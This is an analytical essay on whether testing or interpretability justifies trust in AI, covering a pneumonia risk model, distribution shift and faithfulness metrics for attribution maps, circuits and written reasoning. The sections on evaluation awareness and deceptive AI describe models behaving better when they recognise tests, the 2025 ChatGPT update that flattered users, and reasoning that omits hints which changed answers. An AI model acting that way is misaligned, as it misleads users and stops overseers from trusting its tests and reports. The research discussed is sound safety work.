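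They also do not claim that a reliable system justifies acting on its results. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects when a premature baby is at risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction, and inspecting the algorithm would not show which of them is right. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons for fear.

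It is unclear whether Durán and Jongsma think understanding adds nothing. They say their position does not require transparency, but later they add it to the signs of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient. They do not explain how these two claims fit together.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability matters only as a means to goals such as fairness and reliability. According to *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper of the same name, Krishnan would rather people aim at those goals directly, using whatever tools achieve them. She adds that explaining what caused an output doesn't justify it. If you ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe their neurons firing, you still don't know whether the answer was a good one.

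This is a fair criticism of people who treat interpretability as good in itself. But a means can still be necessary if nothing else achieves the goal, so Krishnan's argument depends on whether testing alone can achieve it.

### The pneumonia model in full

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong.

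The project scored its models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, scored 0.77. On another, the networks were ahead by only about 0.02, but they were still the project's most accurate models.

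The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death came from a less accurate, rule-based system that people could read. Caruana recalls that the project's doctors, when the researchers asked them, said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective, and they knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but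 they could correct it by changing a single weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from the project to train a new readable model, a generalised additive model with extra terms for ten pairs of facts. The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.849 of the best opaque method tested. It had learned the asthma pattern, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana later added heart disease to these conditions, and noted that the old rule-based system had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

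So the data probably did contain other bad patterns, as the researchers had feared. But it is only inferred that the old neural network had learned them, because nobody reported looking inside it. Each discovery came from a second, readable model trained on the same records. A hospital could therefore audit its data with a readable model and still deploy an opaque one, but the audit would catch only the faults that both models had learned.

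### Whether a better trial would have caught it

The pneumonia case shows that a high score on old records can't establish that a model is safe to use. It doesn't refute London, who wants trials that measure patient outcomes. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern would still be useful to an insurance company setting money aside for future care, because including it would improve the company's predictions. The model predicted well who would die under normal care, but the hospital wanted to use it for a different purpose.

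A trial that let the network decide which patients to admit could reveal the fault, but the harm might be hard to see. Suppose the trial has 2,000 patients, and half of them follow the network's advice. If 5% of patients have asthma, 50 asthmatics follow it. Suppose also that staying at home raises their risk of death from 6% to 16%, so that about eight of them die instead of three. At the death rate in the project's data, nearly 11%, about 109 patients would die in each half in any case. Chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 14 deaths, enough to hide the five extra deaths among asthmatics.

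The analysts could look at asthmatics separately, but they would need a reason to pick asthma. If they tested each of the 46 facts separately, two or three would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. LeCun argued in the 2017 debate that researchers can stop a trial early if it goes badly, but they can do this only if they can see that it is going badly.

One safer test is to run the network silently while doctors make their usual decisions, but this would not have worked here, because the asthmatics would still have gone to intensive care and still have done well. A better test would have been for doctors to review every patient the network would have sent home. They would surely have objected to sending the asthmatics home, even without knowing anything about the network's weights. They would have missed dangers they didn't already know about, but so would doctors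 reading a model, since the asthma rule stood out only because everyone knew that asthma was dangerous.

Another safe test is to give the network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compare the two predictions. Repeating this for all 46 facts, and even for all 1,035 pairs of them, would produce a simple explanation of what the network does while still treating it as a black box, so testing and understanding are not entirely separate. The method works because each input already means something, whereas a chest X-ray has no such list of facts to switch on and off.

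Better data would avoid the problem, but collecting it would mean giving some asthmatics ordinary care and recording how many die, which Caruana (2017) noted would be unethical on a slide for an August talk. This seems to me the strongest point in favour of understanding here, because people needed some grounds for judging the network before they could ethically put it in a trial.

### When the conditions change after the test

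Even a well-run trial tests a system only on certain patients, in certain hospitals and with certain equipment. A distribution shift is a change between testing and use, either in the inputs a system receives or in how they relate to the right answers. Grote lists some ordinary causes in medicine: a hospital labels its data differently, treats a different population or uses another kind of camera. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during its development, but it could not grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

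A system may also have learned a shortcut that works only where its data came from. Grote cites a 2021 study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease. A hypothetical network that had learned only that X-rays from the Covid ward carry a certain printed mark might classify 95% of new X-rays from the same hospital correctly. At a hospital that prints the mark on every X-ray, it would diagnose every patient with Covid, so if 10% of them had the disease, it would be right 10% of the time.

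Grote thinks the comparison with drugs fails here. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary patients if the trial included the relevant groups, but a model's performance may not carry over to another hospital in the same city.

The pneumonia data contain a less dramatic example. Caruana and colleagues noticed that their model's curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and found that no patients had a recorded rate in that range. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff entered zero when the rate was normal or had not been measured. A hospital that recorded normal heart rates would therefore give the model values unlike any in its training data. Testing the model on patients from the original records could not have exposed this problem, because staff had entered their heart rates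 the same way.

Each hospital should test the system again on its own patients, and keep doing so. This would have caught the problem in Thailand. But it requires new labelled data at every site, and it finds a problem only after conditions have changed. Someone who knows that a network relies on printed marks can predict that it will fail in a hospital with different marks before it sees a patient there. Understanding therefore adds to a good test record by helping people judge which other settings that record applies to.

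Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new conditions. Developers could instead train the model on much more varied data or remove the misleading cues. He doubts that either would be enough by itself in medicine, because privacy rules keep datasets small and there are too many cues to remove. People also can't foresee a shift by reading the model alone, because they have to know how the new hospital differs from the old one.

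### Models that can recognise a test

A track record is harder to build for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list everything people will use it for. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT caused it to flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the model was tested before release, but the problem became apparent only through users' reports. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this account. The case shows that the tests had a gap, but a test for flattery might have caught the problem as well as any examination of the model's internals.

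More tests don't help as much if a model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will then see it misbehave in only 0.5% of their tests:

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.5%

Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.5%, which is wrong. In the pneumonia case, the network treated a patient the same way whether or not the prediction was part of a test, but when a model recognises tests, testing changes the behaviour that the testers want to measure.

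Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar point about deceit in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He accepts that developers can learn something by interacting with a model, but compares this to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

For this reason, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it later that year. Its researchers identified internal representations linked to recognising artificial test scenarios, suppressed them and ran tests again. In some cases, the model then behaved badly more often, so some of its good behaviour in tests may have depended on recognising them. The model's answers alone could not show this. The evidence is not conclusive, since suppressing part of a representation can disturb a model in other ways. The researchers also had to measure the result by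 watching what the model did, so examining its internals made the behavioural tests more informative but did not replace them.

### How much to expect from looking inside

Amodei hopes for much more, something like an MRI scan for AI models that would very probably detect tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. He says developers can currently find those weaknesses only by trial and error. He was willing to bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also expected extremely capable systems as early as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

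He reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's features. A search that covers so few features can find evidence of deceit, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is honest.

Neel Nanda led the work on modular addition and runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer of defence among several.

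Adding a layer can help a lot even if it is unreliable. If behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models, and an internal check also misses 20%, then together they miss only 4%, provided that their failures are unrelated:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If testing and looking inside a model both miss the same cases, using them together still misses 20%. So the value of looking inside depends more on whether it catches what testing misses than on how often it works overall.

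Nanda complains that people have held behavioural methods to a stricter standard than interpretability. He lists several that don't involve reading the model's internals, such as setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions, or training it further to be more forthcoming. According to an AI-generated abstract of his post, he also suggests using interpretability to change whether a model believes it is in an evaluation, much as Anthropic later did.

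A more sceptical 2023 post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially when countering deceptive models. A reader commented on Nanda's post that even if researchers found a deceptive model by looking inside it, they might struggle to convince anyone else without an example of the model behaving deceptively.

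Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability can become. Amodei doesn't propose to stop testing models, and says that progress in interpretability is not all or nothing. Nanda doesn't think testing is enough. If a model can recognise tests, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Understanding the model doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because an explanation of it might be wrong.

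### Who checks the explanation

Durán and Jongsma turn this last point into an argument against transparency in general. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque algorithm to classify skin cancers and a second algorithm to explain the first. The second produces a convincing-looking decision tree or coloured map of the image. But the hospital understands the second algorithm no better than the first, so it has only moved the problem from one black box to another. The explanation may also leave out variables that matter.

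Durán and Jongsma's argument applies to explanations that come from a separate tool, not to a short list of rules that makes the predictions itself. They also assume that people can trust an explanation only if they understand the tool that produced it. But by their own standard, a good record can justify believing an opaque classifier, so a good record in tests can also justify believing an opaque explainer.

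Explanations can be tested. If the explanation is that a network predicts a lower risk for a patient because the patient has asthma, one can remove the asthma from the patient's record and see whether the predicted risk goes up. Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and see whether others can find it, as Anthropic has done in auditing exercises that Amodei describes. In the abstract of a post, Nanda likewise treats interpretability findings as hypotheses to verify with other methods. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore agree that an explanation gives people a reason to rely on a system only if they can check the explanation.

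## Faithfulness of an explanation to the network's computation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, an explanation's agreement with the network's computation, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers often confuse the two. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasoning.

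### An explanation that convinces without being faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People using the system would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights don't show which words influenced the model. The example is extreme because the system would need access to the correct answers, but the same effect occurs to a lesser degree whenever explanations look better for correct answers.

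Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their performance when using it can measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. They also rule out comparing an explanation with marks people made on the input.

They want the same tests for models whose designers call them interpretable. Researchers treated attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on this.

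They also think it's too easy to show that an explanation is not perfectly faithful, because any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out and so will be wrong for some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps separately for each task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check is worthless unless it can refute the explanation.

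### Deleting what an attribution map highlights

An attribution map can be refuted because it implies that some parts of the input matter more than others. Researchers can delete the parts with the highest scores and see whether the network's confidence falls. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two common scores of this kind, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed for text:

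comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the input, R is the highlighted part, and s is the network's confidence in the class it chose for x. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the network's answer depends on the highlighted part, and a low sufficiency score, because that part alone is enough to produce the same answer.

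The two scores can favour different explanations. Suppose a network is 90% confident that the review "not good, dull" is negative, and two explanations each highlight one word:

| Highlighted word | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| "dull" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Without "not", the review reads "good, dull" and the network's prediction is uncertain, so "not" scores higher on comprehensiveness. But "dull" alone is nearly enough for the network to classify the review as negative, so "dull" scores higher on sufficiency.

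Both scores use only the choice of words, though an attribution map also gives each word a number. A third score, infidelity, tests whether these numbers predict what happens when the input changes:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Suppose a map gives "not" a score of 0.5 and "dull" a score of 0.1, matching how much confidence falls when each word is deleted alone. Adding the scores predicts a fall of 0.6 when both are deleted. But that deletion leaves only "good", so confidence might fall by 0.85, to 0.05. The squared error for this change is 0.25², or about 0.06. The error arises because the effects of deleting the two words don't simply add up, even though each word's score is correct on its own. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

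Deletion has a further problem with images. Suppose a network is 90% confident that an image shows a 3. Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest lowers its confidence to 0.30, so the map's comprehensiveness is 0.60, which looks impressive. But deleting the same number of random pixels lowers confidence to 0.40:

map: 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

random pixels: 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

Removing the pixels the map chose did only 0.10 more damage than removing random pixels. Much of the damage may have come from the removal itself, because the training data contained no digits with missing pixels. Even the 0.10 difference is hard to interpret, since a solid block of missing pixels may do more or less damage than the same number of scattered ones.

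### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much removing pixels can by itself reduce a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed because it had never seen pictures like them.

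They based a test on this, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A better map should lead to a larger drop in accuracy. The training was repeated five times for each combination of method and share of pixels removed, from 10% to 90%.

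To check the test, they made a dataset in which only four of the 16 inputs mattered, and ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after all 12 useless inputs were gone.

Three widely used methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random rankings on photographs of everyday objects, food and birds, and usually did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting maps, did far better than random. Classic SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average of such maps, did not beat random rankings.

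### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one the map was supposed to explain. This matters when a network relies on a shortcut, like the hypothetical one that diagnosed Covid from a mark printed on the X-ray. Suppose a map correctly highlights the mark. If researchers remove the mark and retrain, the new network can learn to diagnose Covid from the lungs instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, which would give the faithful map a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly argues that ROAR indicates how well a method finds a dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular network.

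*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network an extra cue. For example, if a map highlights the strokes of a 3, removing them leaves a hole shaped like a 3, which the network can learn to recognize. Random deletion leaves no such outline, which may partly explain why some maps did worse than random.

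*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports that ROAR also rewards blurry maps. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, because the filter uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections. It also improved the score on ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to fix some of its problems, in 78 of 81 comparisons.

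This is probably because blurry maps remove pixels in solid patches. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks were still 71% accurate after Song and colleagues removed a random half of the pixels, but only 28% accurate after they removed a single random rectangle covering half the picture. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a missing head. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Some of that success may therefore have come from the shape of the removed regions.

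Song and colleagues also prove that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels and its label depends only on the first. The original maps rank one pixel or the other first, depending on the model. An altered version ranks the first pixel first for every model, so it reveals nothing about the model. But removing its top-ranked pixel always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the altered version gets the better ROAR score.

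### Fine-tuning instead of retraining

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps more of the original network by training it only a little further, on inputs with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle gaps. Because the gaps are random, they carry no information about the maps, and one adjusted network can test every map. *F-Fidelity* then removes a random part of what a map highlights, but never a larger share of the input than was removed in the extra training.

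Suppose each image has 1,000 pixels, and the researchers removed up to 10% of them during the extra training. A map highlights 400 pixels, and the researchers want to remove half of those. That would be 200 pixels, twice the training maximum, so they remove only 100.

To compare F-Fidelity with other tests, Zheng and colleagues took maps from an established method and replaced more and more of each map with noise. They assumed that noisier maps were worse, which gave them a correct order for the tests to recover. The hardest case used small photographs and an attribution method called GradCAM. When they removed highlighted pixels, a correlation of −1 meant that a test had put the maps in the right order and +1 meant that it had put them in exactly the wrong one:

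| Test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.99 |
| Random partial removal without extra training | 0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 |

ROAR ranked the noisiest maps as the best. Only F-Fidelity got the order mostly right, and on a second collection of photographs it was exactly right. All four tests ranked the maps correctly when the researchers removed the pixels with the lowest scores instead.

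The main objection to ROAR still partly applies to F-Fidelity, since its extra training also changes the network. A network that relied on one small patch might learn to use other parts of the image if that patch is sometimes missing during training. The change is probably smaller than in ROAR, where training starts again from random weights.

### Keeping a circuit and cutting it out

For circuits, researchers remove parts of the network instead of parts of the input. Let m be a measure of how well the network does a task, M the whole network, C the circuit, and ∅ the network with everything ablated. Two scores correspond roughly to the two for text:

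sufficiency = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

necessity = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

For sufficiency, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the performance remains. For necessity, they ablate the circuit and measure how much is lost. Suppose a language model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after "the capital of France is", and 0.10 with everything ablated. If the probability is 0.66 with only the circuit intact and 0.17 with only the circuit ablated, the scores are

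sufficiency = (0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.8

necessity = (0.80 − 0.17) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.9

Papers name and define these scores differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the first score faithfulness and replaces the second with completeness, the performance left after ablating the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as the difference between the circuit's output probabilities and those of the whole model. Two papers can therefore report different faithfulness figures for the same circuit without contradicting each other.

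A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if the rest of the network has another way to do the task. A large enough circuit will pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity, since the whole network scores 1 on each, so researchers also report the circuit's size. Comparing the circuit with random parts of the network of the same size also helps. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes models given extra training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. On a task of choosing the right name to end a sentence, cutting the circuit's connections left a median accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random connections. This is good evidence that those particular connections mattered.

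The score also depends on which parts of the network researchers leave intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit by ablating only ordinary units in the later layers, leaving the attention layers and the early layers intact, but it sets the zero point of the scale by ablating all of these parts. An empty circuit could therefore score above zero because the test leaves parts outside the circuit intact.

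### What to put in place of a removed part

Researchers can't simply take a part out of a network, because the next layer expects a number from it. They have to choose a replacement, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several options:

- zero
- the part's average value over many inputs
- its value on a different input, such as the same sentence with another country in it
- the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions

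Researchers can also add random noise to the input. Zero has no special meaning in the network's computation, though it may seem the natural choice.

Suppose a unit computes a + b − 4, with negative results set to zero. The value a is 1 for sentences about France and 0 for others, while b is 4 for every sentence. A researcher proposes that a alone is the circuit. If the researcher replaces b with its average, which is 4, the unit's output doesn't change, so the circuit is perfectly sufficient. If the researcher replaces b with zero, a − 4 is negative for every sentence, so the unit always gives 0 and the circuit's sufficiency is zero.

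Both results are correct. The network can distinguish France from other countries without any information from b, but only if b has roughly its usual value. Using the average is therefore the better way to find where the information about France travels. But an average can also mislead, because it may be a value the unit never has on any real input. For example, a unit whose value is always either 1 or −1 may have an average of 0.

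*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often change a circuit's score significantly, so the score partly reflects the method. In *Circuit Condensation*, researchers found circuits by replacing values in the rest of the network with values from altered prompts, then tested some of these circuits with averages instead. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, circuits in two models scored 0.00 with averages, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits seem more sensitive to this choice when more of the network is replaced.

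The choice of replacement also affects the search for important parts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well ablating one component at a time finds backup components in the language model GPT-2. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the resulting ranking scored 0.603 with zeros as the replacement and 0.753 with averages. The paper's own method, which ranks components by their effect when others are already missing, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whatever the replacement.

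Sometimes the choice of replacement value does not change the result of an ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 is 7. Ablating a few attention components made it give the ordinary sum every time, whether the researchers replaced them with zeros, averages or values chosen for each input. A finding that holds for all three is more convincing than one that depends on a single choice. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise measures how much an effect varies with the replacement, and does not assume that one circuit will be right for every replacement.

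A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces values with those from other inputs in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is correct. Gao and colleagues admit that the small circuits in their sparse models do not fully pass it. They replaced values with averages instead, and argue that this is not so bad because unnatural values should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help. They also checked that ablating the circuits destroyed performance. Given their argument, using averages probably doesn't inflate a circuit's measured performance, but the circuits are still incomplete accounts of what the models do.

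### Checking reasoning written in words

When a language model writes out its reasoning before an answer, the text often contains no claim as definite as "these pixels matter". Researchers get around this by planting an influence that they know about:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
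3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

When a model switches its answer after being given a hint, the switch is evidence that the hint affected the answer, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint omits a cause. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues, who found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time.

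But how often models are found to acknowledge hints depends on how acknowledgement is graded. Young collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had switched to a hinted answer, and graded all of them in three ways. A list of 38 text patterns, matching phrases such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted an acknowledgement only if the hint was given as a reason for the answer and not just mentioned in passing, and accepted 69.7%.

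The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. The patterns and panel together found an acknowledgement of the hint in 97.3% of these cases, and Claude found one in 53.9%. In 883 cases the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement that Claude did not, while the reverse happened in two. The models nearly always mentioned the hint, but Claude often judged that they had not presented it as a reason.

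Methods with similar totals can also disagree on many individual cases. For hints about how the answer would be graded, the two methods accepted 80.6% and 77.7% of cases but disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 (19%). The totals were close because most of these disagreements cancelled out.

The choice of method even changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by the panel method but seventh by Claude's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% by the panel method and 74.8% by Claude's judgement. Both scores are far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, but their study used a different prompt and version of the model, so the three figures aren't directly comparable.

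Claude's stricter standard may be no closer to the truth, because Claude saw only the text. It could judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as important, but not whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer. Acknowledging the hint is therefore weak evidence that the explanation as a whole is faithful, though omitting it is stronger evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

Other tests alter the model's reasoning instead of planting a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is missing, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning. A model that credits the professor in a long argument could pass the hint test but fail this one, if the argument had no effect on its answer.

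Researchers can also look for contradictions. If a model answers yes to both "Is the first river longer than the second?" and "Is the second river longer than the first?", and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument probably did not produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

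In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness scores gave opposite verdicts on an average of 48.3% of verbal explanations for a set of common-sense questions, close to the 50% expected if each verdict were the toss of a fair coin. The rate of disagreement ranged from 35.8% to 54.2% across four models.

### The question behind each score

One response to these disagreements is to look for the most accurate score. Shanklin and colleagues argue that for attribution maps and highlighted text this is usually a mistake, because the scores don't measure the same quantity. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but a highlighted word is not a complete claim. It could mean that the network needed the word, or that the word would have been enough. Each score fills in the claim differently, and so answers a different question about what would happen if something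 changed. The same is true of the scores for circuits and written reasoning:

| Score | Question |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How much confidence would the network lose without the highlighted input? |
| Sufficiency of highlighted input | How much confidence would it lose if it had only the highlighted input? |
| Infidelity | If the input changed, how far would the network's response be from the one the map predicts? |
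| ROAR | How accurate would a new network be if it had to learn without the highlighted input? |
| F-Fidelity | How much accuracy would a network used to gaps lose if part of the highlighted input were missing? |
| Sufficiency of a circuit | How much of the behaviour would remain if everything outside the circuit had replacement values? |
| Necessity of a circuit | How much of the behaviour would disappear if the circuit had replacement values? |
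| Planted hint | If a hint changed the answer, would the written reasoning acknowledge it? |
| Edited reasoning | Would the answer change if the written reasoning were different? |

The right question to ask about an explanation depends on how people want to use it. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of loan refusals in the United States, where lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Official guidance allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or the average for all applicants.

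Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history:

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for credit history | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 18 | 15 | Income, by 8 points |
| All applicants | 14 | 22 | Credit history, by 10 points |

The lender could truthfully give either reason. One purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve, and the first comparison seems better for that, since this applicant needs to match the people who only just qualified, not the average applicant.

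## Reliability of explanations and of the scores given to them

Once a lender has decided to compare an applicant with people who only just qualified, it should get the same reason for the refusal every time it repeats the calculation. Reliability is the tendency of a measurement to give the same result when someone repeats it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recent work argues that claims in interpretability should be reproducible as well as falsifiable. What counts as reproducing a result depends on what the researcher changes:

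| What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| The random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices | The explanation |
| The explanation method | Which parts of the input or network matter |
| The input, very slightly | The explanation, unless the network handles the new input differently |
| The person rating an explanation | The rating |
| The random choices made during scoring | The score |

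A reliable result can still be wrong. The edge filter that Hooker and colleagues used as a comparison highlights the same pixels in a photograph every time, but people can't learn anything about the network from it because it doesn't use the network.

### Different methods for the same prediction

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

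All but one of the 25 thought it pointless to compare the methods' numbers directly. LIME reports the weights of a linear model, while SHAP divides the predicted probability among the inputs. The data scientists looked instead at which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, of which the simplest is

feature agreement = (inputs in both top-k lists) / k

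Suppose two methods each pick the top 5 of 20 inputs to a loan model, with a plus sign for inputs that count towards refusal:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt (+) | income (−) |
| 2 | age (+) | debt (+) |
| 3 | bankruptcy (+) | bankruptcy (−) |
| 4 | savings (−) | late payments (+) |
| 5 | rent (+) | years in job (−) |

The lists share two of their five inputs, debt and bankruptcy, so feature agreement is 40%. Rank agreement counts only shared inputs in the same position. Only bankruptcy qualifies, so rank agreement is 20%. Sign agreement counts only shared inputs with the same sign, and is also 20% because only debt qualifies. Signed rank agreement is zero because no shared input has both the same position and the same sign. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of inputs chosen by the user, such as whether both put salary above credit score.

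The 40% agreement could easily arise by chance. Two lists of five inputs picked at random from the 20 would share 5 × 5/20 = 1.25 inputs on average, or 25%, and would share at least two 37% of the time. If the model had only eight inputs, any two lists of five would share at least two, so 40% would be the lowest possible score. Feature agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of inputs.

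Krishna and colleagues found that six explanation methods often disagreed when tested on four datasets and eight models. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

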